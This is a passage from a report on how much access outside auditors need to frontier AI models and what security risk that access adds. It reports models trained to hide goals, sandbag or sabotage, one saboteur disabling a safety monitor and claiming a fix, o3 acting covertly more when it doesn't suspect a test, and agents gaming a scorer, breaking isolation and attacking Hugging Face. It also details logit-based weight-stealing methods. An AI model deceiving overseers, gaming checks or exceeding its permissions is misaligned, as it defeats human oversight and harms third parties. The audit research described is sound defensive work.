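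Activations seem to help probes recognise new lies, but not enough for an auditor to rely on activations. Goyal and colleagues give figures for both the reply text and full access in eight combinations of model and new lie. Full access scored higher in all eight, with an average of 0.68 compared with 0.54 for the reply text. Goyal and colleagues also report that extra access sometimes made the probes worse at recognising new lies, which is true if one compares activations with log-probabilities. For Llama's wrong answers, log-probabilities alone had scored 0.57.

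Even a detector that scores 0.98 can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, among 100,000 replies it would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest answers. Someone would have to review all 5,085 flagged replies, of which fewer than 2% would be lies.

Other comparisons have found smaller gains. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Parrack and colleagues in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones. They also cite a finding from Liars' Bench, the source of their conversations, that existing detectors systematically fail on some types of lie. This happens especially when nothing in the conversation gives the lie away, which is when an auditor would most want a probe to work.

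The first two audits are weaker evidence about frontier models than the third because their classifiers had only five inputs and 56 hidden neurons. Many of the charts, including those behind much of the fairness comparison, also show only the best of 64 runs, as scored on the test data. A real auditor couldn't select the most accurate run this way. The lie-detection scores given here avoid this problem because they are averages. All the scores may underestimate what auditors could achieve at each level of access, since someone may design better probes.

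Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together, and that an auditor who can't get one might negotiate for more of another. Their results support such trades for fairness audits but mostly not for lie detection, at least with the amounts of data they tried.

### Four teams and a hidden goal

Supporters of deeper access often cite a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues organised in 2025. They gave a model a hidden goal, trained it to keep the goal secret, and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what to look for. The goal was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues high marks from whatever grades it instead of doing the task properly. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, did not.

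The game can't show which of the two advantages mattered, access to the weights or access to the training data. A team could have discovered the goal by searching the training data alone or by analysing the weights alone. Only one team had limited access, and it may have been less skilled or unlucky. The same people can't settle this by playing again, because they now know the goal.

Because AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like, Anthropic replayed the game with them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, but the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning, which suggests that access to the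 internals helped in addition to access to the data. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may have been unusually well suited to it.

Access to training data can help auditors even if they can't access the weights. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only query models failed to find planted secret loyalties unless they knew whom the models favoured, whereas a check of the training data flagged the planted examples. A developer that refuses auditors access to the weights could therefore still help them a great deal by letting them search the data. It may not prefer this to giving them access to the weights, though, because the data reveals more about its methods.

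### When black-box tools win

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive comparison of auditing tools, gives little support to the idea that auditors find more when they can see more. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they used two methods to instil it and two to train the model not to confess.

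The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it, and succeeds if any guess is right. The basic version of the auditor can only chat with the model, while the other 12 versions each get an additional tool. Each version investigated every model 16 times.

Agents that could only chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and all three were black-box. One prefills the model's reply, which means starting it with words the auditor chooses. Another has the model write the user's next message. The most successful tool drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In all three, a second AI model writes a wide range of prompts and returns the results to the agent.

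One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and having it write the user's part of a conversation helped expose this. The imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent claimed to work for different employers and noticed the favouritism. No white-box tool helped with this behaviour.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, cut success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

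White-box tools had some individual successes. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, pointed the agent towards AI regulation in a model with a hidden scepticism of it. The agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But two of the black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

The most useful black-box comparison for auditors may be between the same three techniques with and without a second model to write the prompts. Without the second model, agents did no better than with chat alone. For raw text completion, adding it raised the success rate from about 35% to 58%. The access was identical, so the whole improvement came from using it better. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without the second model, the agents never tried raw text completion.

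This also suggests why AuditBench may understate the value of white-box access. Several of its white-box tools analysed activations from 50 generic prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to test a specific suspicion. The output was noisy, and a fairly small AI model had to interpret it. One of the audited models cheats on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to competitive programming in that model, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating, which a more capable auditor might have caught.

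Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that used only prompts. An auditor would need the earlier version of the model to do this. The behaviours planted in such experiments may also leave unusually clear traces, because researchers add them through brief, narrow training.

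AuditBench's black-box tools also differ somewhat from what a paying customer gets. They include prefilling and raw text completion, which a developer has to permit and may have safety reasons not to offer to the public. Still, these tools reveal no activations, so it is sensible for auditors to request them before negotiating access to the model's internals.

### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

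Sandbagging is particularly hard to detect by conversation, because a model imitating a weaker one gives the same answers the weaker one would. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well auditors can detect it. A red team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three had harmless but suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives.

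A blue team of auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

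The probes did better than black-box methods on one of the sandbagging models, correctly indicating deception across many tests. But the double negatives triggered false alarms, and as with the lie detectors, the auditors couldn't reliably tell real signs of deception from harmless oddities.

Fine-tuning was useful despite the blue team's poor score. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test, it always recovered its full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. For many safety decisions, that hardly matters. A developer who needs to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon can use the score after training in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training as a short-term precaution.

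This evidence supports giving auditors fine-tuning access, which a developer can provide without showing anyone the weights or activations. But the red team built the sandbagging in and could switch it off with a password. Sandbagging that a model developed on its own might persist after training on a single example. Auditors also need at least one correct answer for the kind of task they are testing, because training on other tests did not work. That answer may be hard to get if the ability is dangerous or beyond human experts.

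Black-box testing does much better when a model isn't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's detection of misaligned behaviour and said the problem was fixed. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

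The agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but lost those examples when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The human reviewer found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Giving a person two hours to read may have helped more than another level of access would have. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, and one of them wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning.

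### Does the model behave differently in a test?

Researchers have also changed what a model seemed to believe about its situation to see how its behavior changed. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

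The two kinds of edit pushed o3's behaviour in opposite directions, so its suspicion probably affected how it behaved. If the editing itself had disturbed the model, both kinds would probably have pushed its behaviour in the same direction. An audit based on the 13.2% rate measured without edits could have seriously understated the problem, though neither figure necessarily matches the rate among real users, who don't present o3 with scenarios built to tempt it.

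Apollo Research uses this result to argue for white-box access, but that goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning and let it continue from there, but they didn't have to read its activations. A developer could allow such editing through a special interface without exposing any of the model's internals.

An auditor can't remove a model's suspicion by deleting text if the model never writes that suspicion down, so the figures for Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5% unspoken against 0.8% spoken, matter more to the case for giving auditors access to activations. Anthropic measured unspoken suspicion with probes, built by contrasting sets of prompts, and with a tool that translates activations into words. Apollo Research reports that another such translation tool, the natural language autoencoder, later found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model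 had not mentioned it.

The ratio of eight to one shows how much an auditor could miss by reading only the reasoning, but the exact rates are less reliable because nobody has an independent record of what the model suspected to check the tools against. A probe might react to wording that is common in tests even if the model doesn't suspect a test. A model can also notice a test without changing its behaviour.

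Anthropic's steering experiments get around part of this difficulty. The company suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common. This is better evidence than a probe reading, because the behaviour changed when the signal did. It is also the clearest case of a test that outsiders can't run with queries alone, although they could ask the developer to apply the steering for them.

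### When queries are enough

For some models, full access adds almost nothing to an audit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. Astra could only submit patient data and read the predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes.

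Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two of the models. Its description of how those models worked then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their scores, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Neither model had a planted flaw, so the test doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws. But Astra found nearly all the planted flaws using queries alone, so there was little room for improvement.

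Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but very small problems, while 15% of the checkable reports described things that weren't in the model. The auditor's difficulty was sorting out its findings, and access to the weights would not obviously have helped with that.

These models have 25 inputs each, and nobody had trained them to conceal anything. An auditor can change one input at a time and soon cover most of what the model does. A language model accepts almost any text, so the same approach would leave nearly all of its behaviour untested. The result is encouraging for hospitals that buy prediction tools and can't see inside them, but it is weak evidence about frontier models.

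Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model (black-box access), and that the question under investigation should determine what else the auditor gets. Training data or a description of the training method can't replace the model, because the same data and method can produce models that behave quite differently. Queries test the actual system, reveal little about how it works, and can still be used after the developer redesigns it. (Cen later co-wrote the study with Goyal and Ho.)

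One proposal for deciding on further access is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system treats two groups equally, and asks how much evidence it would take to overturn it. For example, if a hiring tool approves 50% of men and 45% of women in a test with 100 of each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −9 to 19 percentage points. That is too wide to overturn a legal presumption that the tool is fair. It is also too wide for the company to prove that the gap is under 10 points, if the law requires that instead. If the auditor runs more queries, testing 2,000 of each, and the approval rates stay the same, the interval shrinks to between 2 and 8 points. That is enough to prove, without deeper access, that a gap exists and that it is under 10 points.

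The example also shows why the burden of proof matters in a dispute about access. A developer gains by giving the auditor as little access as possible if the auditor must prove a fault, but poor access hurts the developer's case if the developer must prove that the model is safe.

Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 counted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. Its own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen how the system scored posts might have asked about it much earlier, without needing access to the model's weights.

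The o3 and Mythos Preview experiments suggest that some models now behave differently when a situation looks like a test. This weakens Cen and Alur's argument that AI suits black-box audits because an AI system, unlike a hiring manager who knows that someone is checking, can't misreport how it would behave. Under their own framework, questions about intent or deception would now require more than the minimum access.

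The table applies their approach to the questions in this section. "Least access" means the lowest level that has been of real use, often less than a careful auditor would want.

| Audit question | Least access that helps | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Black-box, with enough queries | Good: the gap depends only on outputs, though the experiments used small classifiers |
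| Does a simple prediction model contain a serious flaw? | Black-box | Good for small clinical models; untested on language models |
| Does the model openly sabotage its developer? | Black-box, plus its written reasoning and a person to read the transcripts | Moderate: one game, in which the saboteurs did not hide |
| Did the developer return the response to the auditor's own query? | Raw scores; activations help further | Limited: small classifiers and modest accuracy |
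| Is a particular reply a lie? | Log-probabilities help a little, one layer of activations much more | Good for familiar kinds of lie; weak for new ones |
| Does the model have a hidden goal or bias? | Prefilling and raw text completion, or a search of the training data | Mixed: black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but the winning teams in the 2025 game had weights and data |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning | Good for recovering the planted abilities tested; weak for proving that a model hid them |
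| Does suspicion of a test change its behaviour? | Editing its reasoning; steering its activations if the suspicion is unspoken | Moderate: clear effects in a few models, uncertain rates |
| Did the developer follow good practice? | Documents and staff | Argument and past cases, no controlled comparison |

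## How much each kind of access exposes

The activations that help an auditor detect when a model is lying could also help a thief reconstruct part of the model. But employees, cloud companies, suppliers and customers already have some access to frontier models, and any of them could leak something. Judging an audit therefore requires knowing how much it adds to this existing risk.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

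Hurel and colleagues rate these risks in their Access–Risk Matrix, which pairs each kind of access an evaluator might get with seven security risks and with the use of a model to cause real-world harm. A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes an attack noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means there is no rating.

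| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Tampering with the model | Jailbreak | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
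| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Servers and hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access, the ability to change a model's internals, has four high ratings, more than any other kind of access. The main reason is that a backdoor or a removed safeguard can affect every later user. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted backdoors survived safety training, so a developer can't count on routine training to remove them. They also cite Lermen and colleagues, who efficiently removed the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it.

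These ratings matter much less if an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes.

Even queries carry risk. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models by abusing the ordinary interface with automated queries, without breaking in. An attacker can also study which requests a model refuses, then look for ways around the refusals.

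But paying customers can do all of this too. Jailbreaks through queries get a high rating because people carry out jailbreaks by typing prompts, but an auditor who types prompts into a released model adds almost nothing to that risk. An auditor adds more risk by querying an unreleased model, or one without its filters, because few other people can. The matrix does not separate these cases. It rates how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.

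It also puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, though much of the disagreement between auditors and developers is about whether auditors can have the activations without the weights. The row is rated high for theft because an auditor could copy the weights directly. An auditor who receives only a probe's results can't do that, but the request would fall in the same row.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that queries and test results carry the lowest overall risk. Their ratings don't quite support this, since configuration has no high ratings and connected tools have only two ratings of any kind. On a crude count of low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, write access scores highest with 18, followed by access to servers and hardware with 16. Auditors can usually do without access to servers and hardware, so developers can refuse it with little harm to the audit.

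The ratings are expert judgements based on published research, reported incidents, and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The study involved 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them as evidence accumulates. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the example incidents did not involve evaluators.

Google supported the project, and developers may benefit if outside access looks dangerous. However, evaluators also contributed, including Apollo Research's Hobbhahn, and the first recommendation in Hurel and colleagues' online summary gives developers little support for refusing access: "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation".

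### How outputs reveal weights

Theft through queries has a medium rating even though customers see only a model's answers, not its weights. The scores behind those answers come directly from the last layer of weights and contain some information about it.

Suppose the small network with eight weights could also answer "maybe", with a score of 1.5·h₁ + 2·h₂. For the input (1, 2), its scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" are 2, 1 and 3. For the input (1, 0), they are 7, −1.5 and 5.5. The score for "maybe" is the sum of the other two for every input. An outsider who notices this pattern can infer that all three scores come from two activations. The outsider also learns that each weight leading to "maybe" is the sum of the corresponding weights for "yes" and "no", but not the value of any of these weights.

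A language model has the same structure on a much larger scale. The smallest LLaMA-family model in the experiments described below, LLaMA 7B, scores 32,000 tokens using 4,096 activations. The number of activations is called the model's width. Once someone has the logits for 4,096 sufficiently different prompts, the logits for any further prompt are a combination of those they already have. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds how many prompts this takes, which is the width. It also recovers the last layer of weights in a scrambled form, like the relation between "yes", "no" and "maybe".

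Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. To recover all the logits, the researchers boosted four tokens at a time into the top five beside a fixed reference token, subtracted the boost, and moved on to the next four. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

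"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. This revealed their widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which had not been public. The researchers also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full last layers of these two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but chose not to do it in order to protect the weights.

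Carlini and colleagues recovered nothing below the last layer and saw no immediate practical use for what they recovered. The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an openly available model they used to check the method, the last layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggested several defences, such as not letting users boost tokens and see log-probabilities in the same query, a combination that makes the attack ten times cheaper. It also suggested adding noise to the logits, though this makes the model less useful. Khilar (2026) tested noise on a toy model in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* and found that it made the recovered weights less accurate but never hid the model's width.

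Commercial interfaces now typically return at most 20 probabilities per token, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). This limit gives less protection against distillation than it might seem to. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that when the listed probabilities are exact, an imitator's uncertainty is determined by the total probability of the omitted tokens. If the top 20 tokens account for 99% of the probability, only 1% remains hidden.

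Hurel and colleagues count logits as part of grey-box access (AL2), which does not include the full weights. But a developer that gave an auditor all the logits for a few thousand prompts would also give away the last layer. The developer can avoid this by returning only the scores the audit needs. For example, an auditor measuring how likely a model is to give a forbidden answer needs the probability of that answer, not the scores of 100,000 other tokens.

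### What activations add

Nobody has extended the attack on commercial models beyond the last layer. Khilar argues that a cleverer method wouldn't solve this, because many different sets of deeper weights produce exactly the same outputs, so outputs alone can't show which set a model has. In one toy model, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a deeper layer's first matrix without affecting any output. The analysis covers only toy models, so it suggests a limit for frontier models but doesn't prove one.

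Activations can remove that obstacle. Suppose an auditor can see the numbers that go into one block of weights and the numbers that come out, before the network does anything else to them. Each input-output pair gives a set of simple equations in the unknown weights. If the block takes in 16,384 numbers and produces 16,384, then 16,384 sufficiently different pairs determine all 268 million of its weights, apart from rounding errors. The same method recovered the small network's first layer from three inputs.

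Most probes need far less access than this. They read activations at one point between layers, and the network performs several operations before the next such point, so the equations are much harder to solve. Gradients could also help a thief. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work that used gradients to copy a simple two-layer network almost exactly, but they say such methods don't scale to commercial language models.

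Stealing weights through activations is also inefficient. At two bytes per number, the pairs in this example take up about 1.1 gigabytes, while the weights they reveal take up 0.54 gigabytes. A thief who could get that much data out would do better to copy the weights directly.

### Limiting how much can leave

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights, unlike emails or source code, are very large files. A developer can therefore protect them by limiting how much data leaves. If a connection can carry only 10 gigabytes, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes through it, even with complete control of the computer at the other end.

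Suppose a model has one trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, and an auditor may take out 1 megabyte of results a day. Over a 60-day audit, the auditor could take out 60 megabytes, or 0.003% of the model's size. Copying the whole model at that rate would take almost 5,500 years.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compressing the weights first makes them easier to steal, so developers should consider the compressed size when setting the limit. But even if a thief compressed this model to a sixteenth of its size, 60 megabytes would be only 0.05% of the compressed copy.

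The limit works only if the auditor doesn't need to export much data, and activations take up a lot of space. In a model with a width of 16,384, one layer produces 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 gigabytes per million tokens at two bytes per number. With an allowance of 1 megabyte a day, an auditor could export one layer's activations for about 30 tokens a day, or a sentence or two.

If the developer raised the allowance to 33 gigabytes a day so that the auditor could export the activations, the connection could carry 1.97 terabytes in 60 days, nearly the size of the whole model. Even if the auditor exported only activations, someone who broke into the machine could use the same connection to send out the weights.

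Exporting only a probe's scores avoids the problem. One two-byte score per token comes to 2 megabytes for a million tokens. If those tokens make up 1,000 conversations and the auditor needs one score per conversation, the total is 2 kilobytes. The auditor could even export a simple probe itself, which has one weight per activation and so takes up about 33 kilobytes.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), guidance aimed at the highest of RAND's security levels, recommends much the same approach. A hardware cap limits the flow of data out of the zone that holds the weights, and systems that need large amounts of data go inside the zone. Organisations can also combine results or extract only the necessary information before sending data out.

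Limits on outgoing data are much easier to apply to an audit than to a commercial service, which has to send customers their answers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A connection with that capacity could send out the 2-terabyte model in two days, though a reader of the post pointed out that someone would notice if every customer's request failed in the meantime. The auditor's connection in the example has a millionth of that capacity. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing a model's text so that commercial services can have stricter limits too. Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

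The arithmetic holds only if data cannot leave the auditor's machine any other way. If the same login also works on a system with an ordinary internet connection, the limit does not protect the weights.

### Secrets too short to block

A size limit does not protect short secrets. One megabyte holds about 170,000 words of English, and a developer could describe its most valuable training method in a page or two. An access key is a few dozen characters, and each of the model widths that OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish is a single number.

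Developers can have someone read all outgoing data, but reading time quickly becomes the tighter constraint. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would take about 11 hours to read a megabyte of text. Separate allowances make more sense, with a generous one for numerical scores and a much smaller one for prose, although a determined thief could still disguise a paragraph as a column of scores.

The weights and the methods therefore need different protection. An output limit can make it practically impossible to steal the weights through an auditor's connection. The best way to protect methods is to show them only to auditors who need them. An auditor reviewing a training run needs the training recipe, but one testing a deception probe usually doesn't.

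### People who already have access

Developers trust many people with short secrets, and some of those people may betray that trust. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) describes the device as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room to discuss proprietary research, products and dealings with governments.

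OpenAI found the device on September 30, a few days after someone had planted it. The recordings were encrypted, so OpenAI couldn't examine them, and it is unclear which conversations the device captured, if any. The company says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

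If the allegations are true, the engineer sought information that people said aloud, which no limit on outgoing data could have protected. An auditor working in the building could do the same. But the engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and allegedly had no permission to enter the room, so access to the building was enough to create the risk, without any access to a model's internals. The former Google employee Linwei Ding was also an insider. Justice Department prosecutors said he copied trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies.

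Suppliers create risks even when their staff mean no harm. The security startup Cathedral said in October 2026 that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT systems among those reached. The exposed material included salary details and internal messages.

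Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion had not exposed weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the company also said it had noticed part of the intrusion through its own monitoring before hearing from Cathedral, and cut the agents off the same day. Still, internal messages are likely to contain short secrets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

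Contractors can also expose information by mistake. Hurel and colleagues cite a July 2025 Business Insider report that a company working for Anthropic had left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI in a folder that anyone online could open. Nobody has reported any misuse of the guidance, but it is the kind of training information that developers hesitate to show auditors.

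Cloud companies have deeper access than most auditors ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models largely in other companies' data centres, where those companies' staff maintain the machines that hold the weights. Encryption and separation of duties can keep those staff from reading the weights, but the developer still depends on the cloud company's security. Hurel and colleagues consider access to infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Carlini and colleagues cite research showing that someone who shares a server with a language model can work out the size of every hidden layer.

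None of these incidents is known to have exposed weights, and none involved an auditor. They show that developers accept some outside access when they need it to do business, so risk alone is a poor reason to refuse an audit. But the incidents are not evidence that auditors are safer than employees or suppliers. Developers can discipline employees and watch them every day, and they choose suppliers partly for their security, while a small evaluator may have no security team.

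The lack of known leaks from deep audits is weak evidence too, because so few of these audits have been done. If auditors had completed ten without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 26% per audit, at the 95% confidence level.

### Weighing the audit against the theft

Deeper access is worth giving if the harm it is expected to avert exceeds the harm it is expected to cause. In symbols:

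f × d × H > t × L

Here f is the chance that the model has a serious hidden fault, d is how much deeper access raises the chance that the auditor finds the fault and the developer fixes it, and H is the harm the fault would otherwise do. Deeper access also raises the probability of theft by t, and L is the harm a theft would do.

An audit adds less risk than the chance of theft through the auditor, because someone might steal the weights another way. Suppose there is a 20% chance of that during the model's useful life, and an independent 0.1% chance of theft through the auditor. The audit then raises the total chance of theft by 0.08 percentage points rather than 0.1, because in a fifth of cases someone would have stolen the weights without the audit.

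Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault that would do $100 billion of harm, and that theft of its weights would do $50 billion. If deeper access raises the chance of finding and fixing the fault by 10 percentage points, it averts an expected $200 million of harm (0.02 × 0.1 × $100 billion). If it raises the chance by only 1 point, it averts $20 million.

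| Arrangement | Added chance of theft (illustrative) | Expected harm from theft | Worth it for a 10-point gain ($200 million)? | Worth it for a 1-point gain ($20 million)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor holds a copy of the weights | 2% | $1 billion | No | No |
| Auditor works remotely and exports activations | 0.1% | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Auditor works on the developer's servers and exports only scores | 0.01% | $5 million | Yes | Yes |

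The added chance of theft determines the answer in most of these cases, because it varies 200-fold between the arrangements. Doubling or halving the harm from a theft wouldn't change any of the answers. A more capable model can also do more damage both through a hidden fault and if it is stolen, so the two harms tend to rise together.

The result also depends on the chance of a serious fault. If that chance were a hundred times smaller, even the safest arrangement would fail the test, because a 10-point gain would avert only $2 million of expected harm. People who disagree about how dangerous frontier models are will therefore disagree about audits even if they agree on security. The auditor and developer can change the chance of theft by choosing a different arrangement, but not the chance of a serious fault.

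Deeper access that doesn't improve the audit isn't worthwhile at any level of security. For a fairness audit in which extra queries work nearly as well as activations, d is close to zero. The same test applies to each further step in access. If holding a copy of the weights raised the 10-point gain to 12 points, it would avert another $40 million of harm but add $995 million in expected harm compared with working on the developer's servers.

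The result of the inequality also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the developer would bear $10 billion of the harm from a fault, with the public bearing the rest, and $40 billion of the harm from a theft. If an auditor worked remotely and exported activations, the developer would expect to gain $20 million from a 10-point improvement and lose $40 million from the risk of theft, so it would refuse. Counting everyone's losses, the same access prevents $200 million of expected harm and adds $50 million. Auditors have the opposite bias, because they bear little of the harm from a theft and so may ask for more access than their work justifies.

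The harm side of the comparison needs separate terms for leaked methods and tampering. An output limit can make t very small and still leave a developer's training methods exposed, so an auditor who reads training records has to justify a different risk from one who runs a probe.

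## What companies have allowed embedded evaluators to see

Protecting the weights does not explain all the restrictions in the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with outside evaluators in 2026. Many of the terms concern which questions evaluators may ask, which employees they may talk to and what they may publish. Most of these terms have some connection to trade secrets, but a few mainly give the company influence over the findings.

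### Six days inside OpenAI

The best-documented case is an investigation that OpenAI hosted after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, an error in the benchmark. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

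METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the investigators could and could not do. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

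The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. It covered only June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigators could not look into either.

The investigators also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for records, and OpenAI decided what to hand over.

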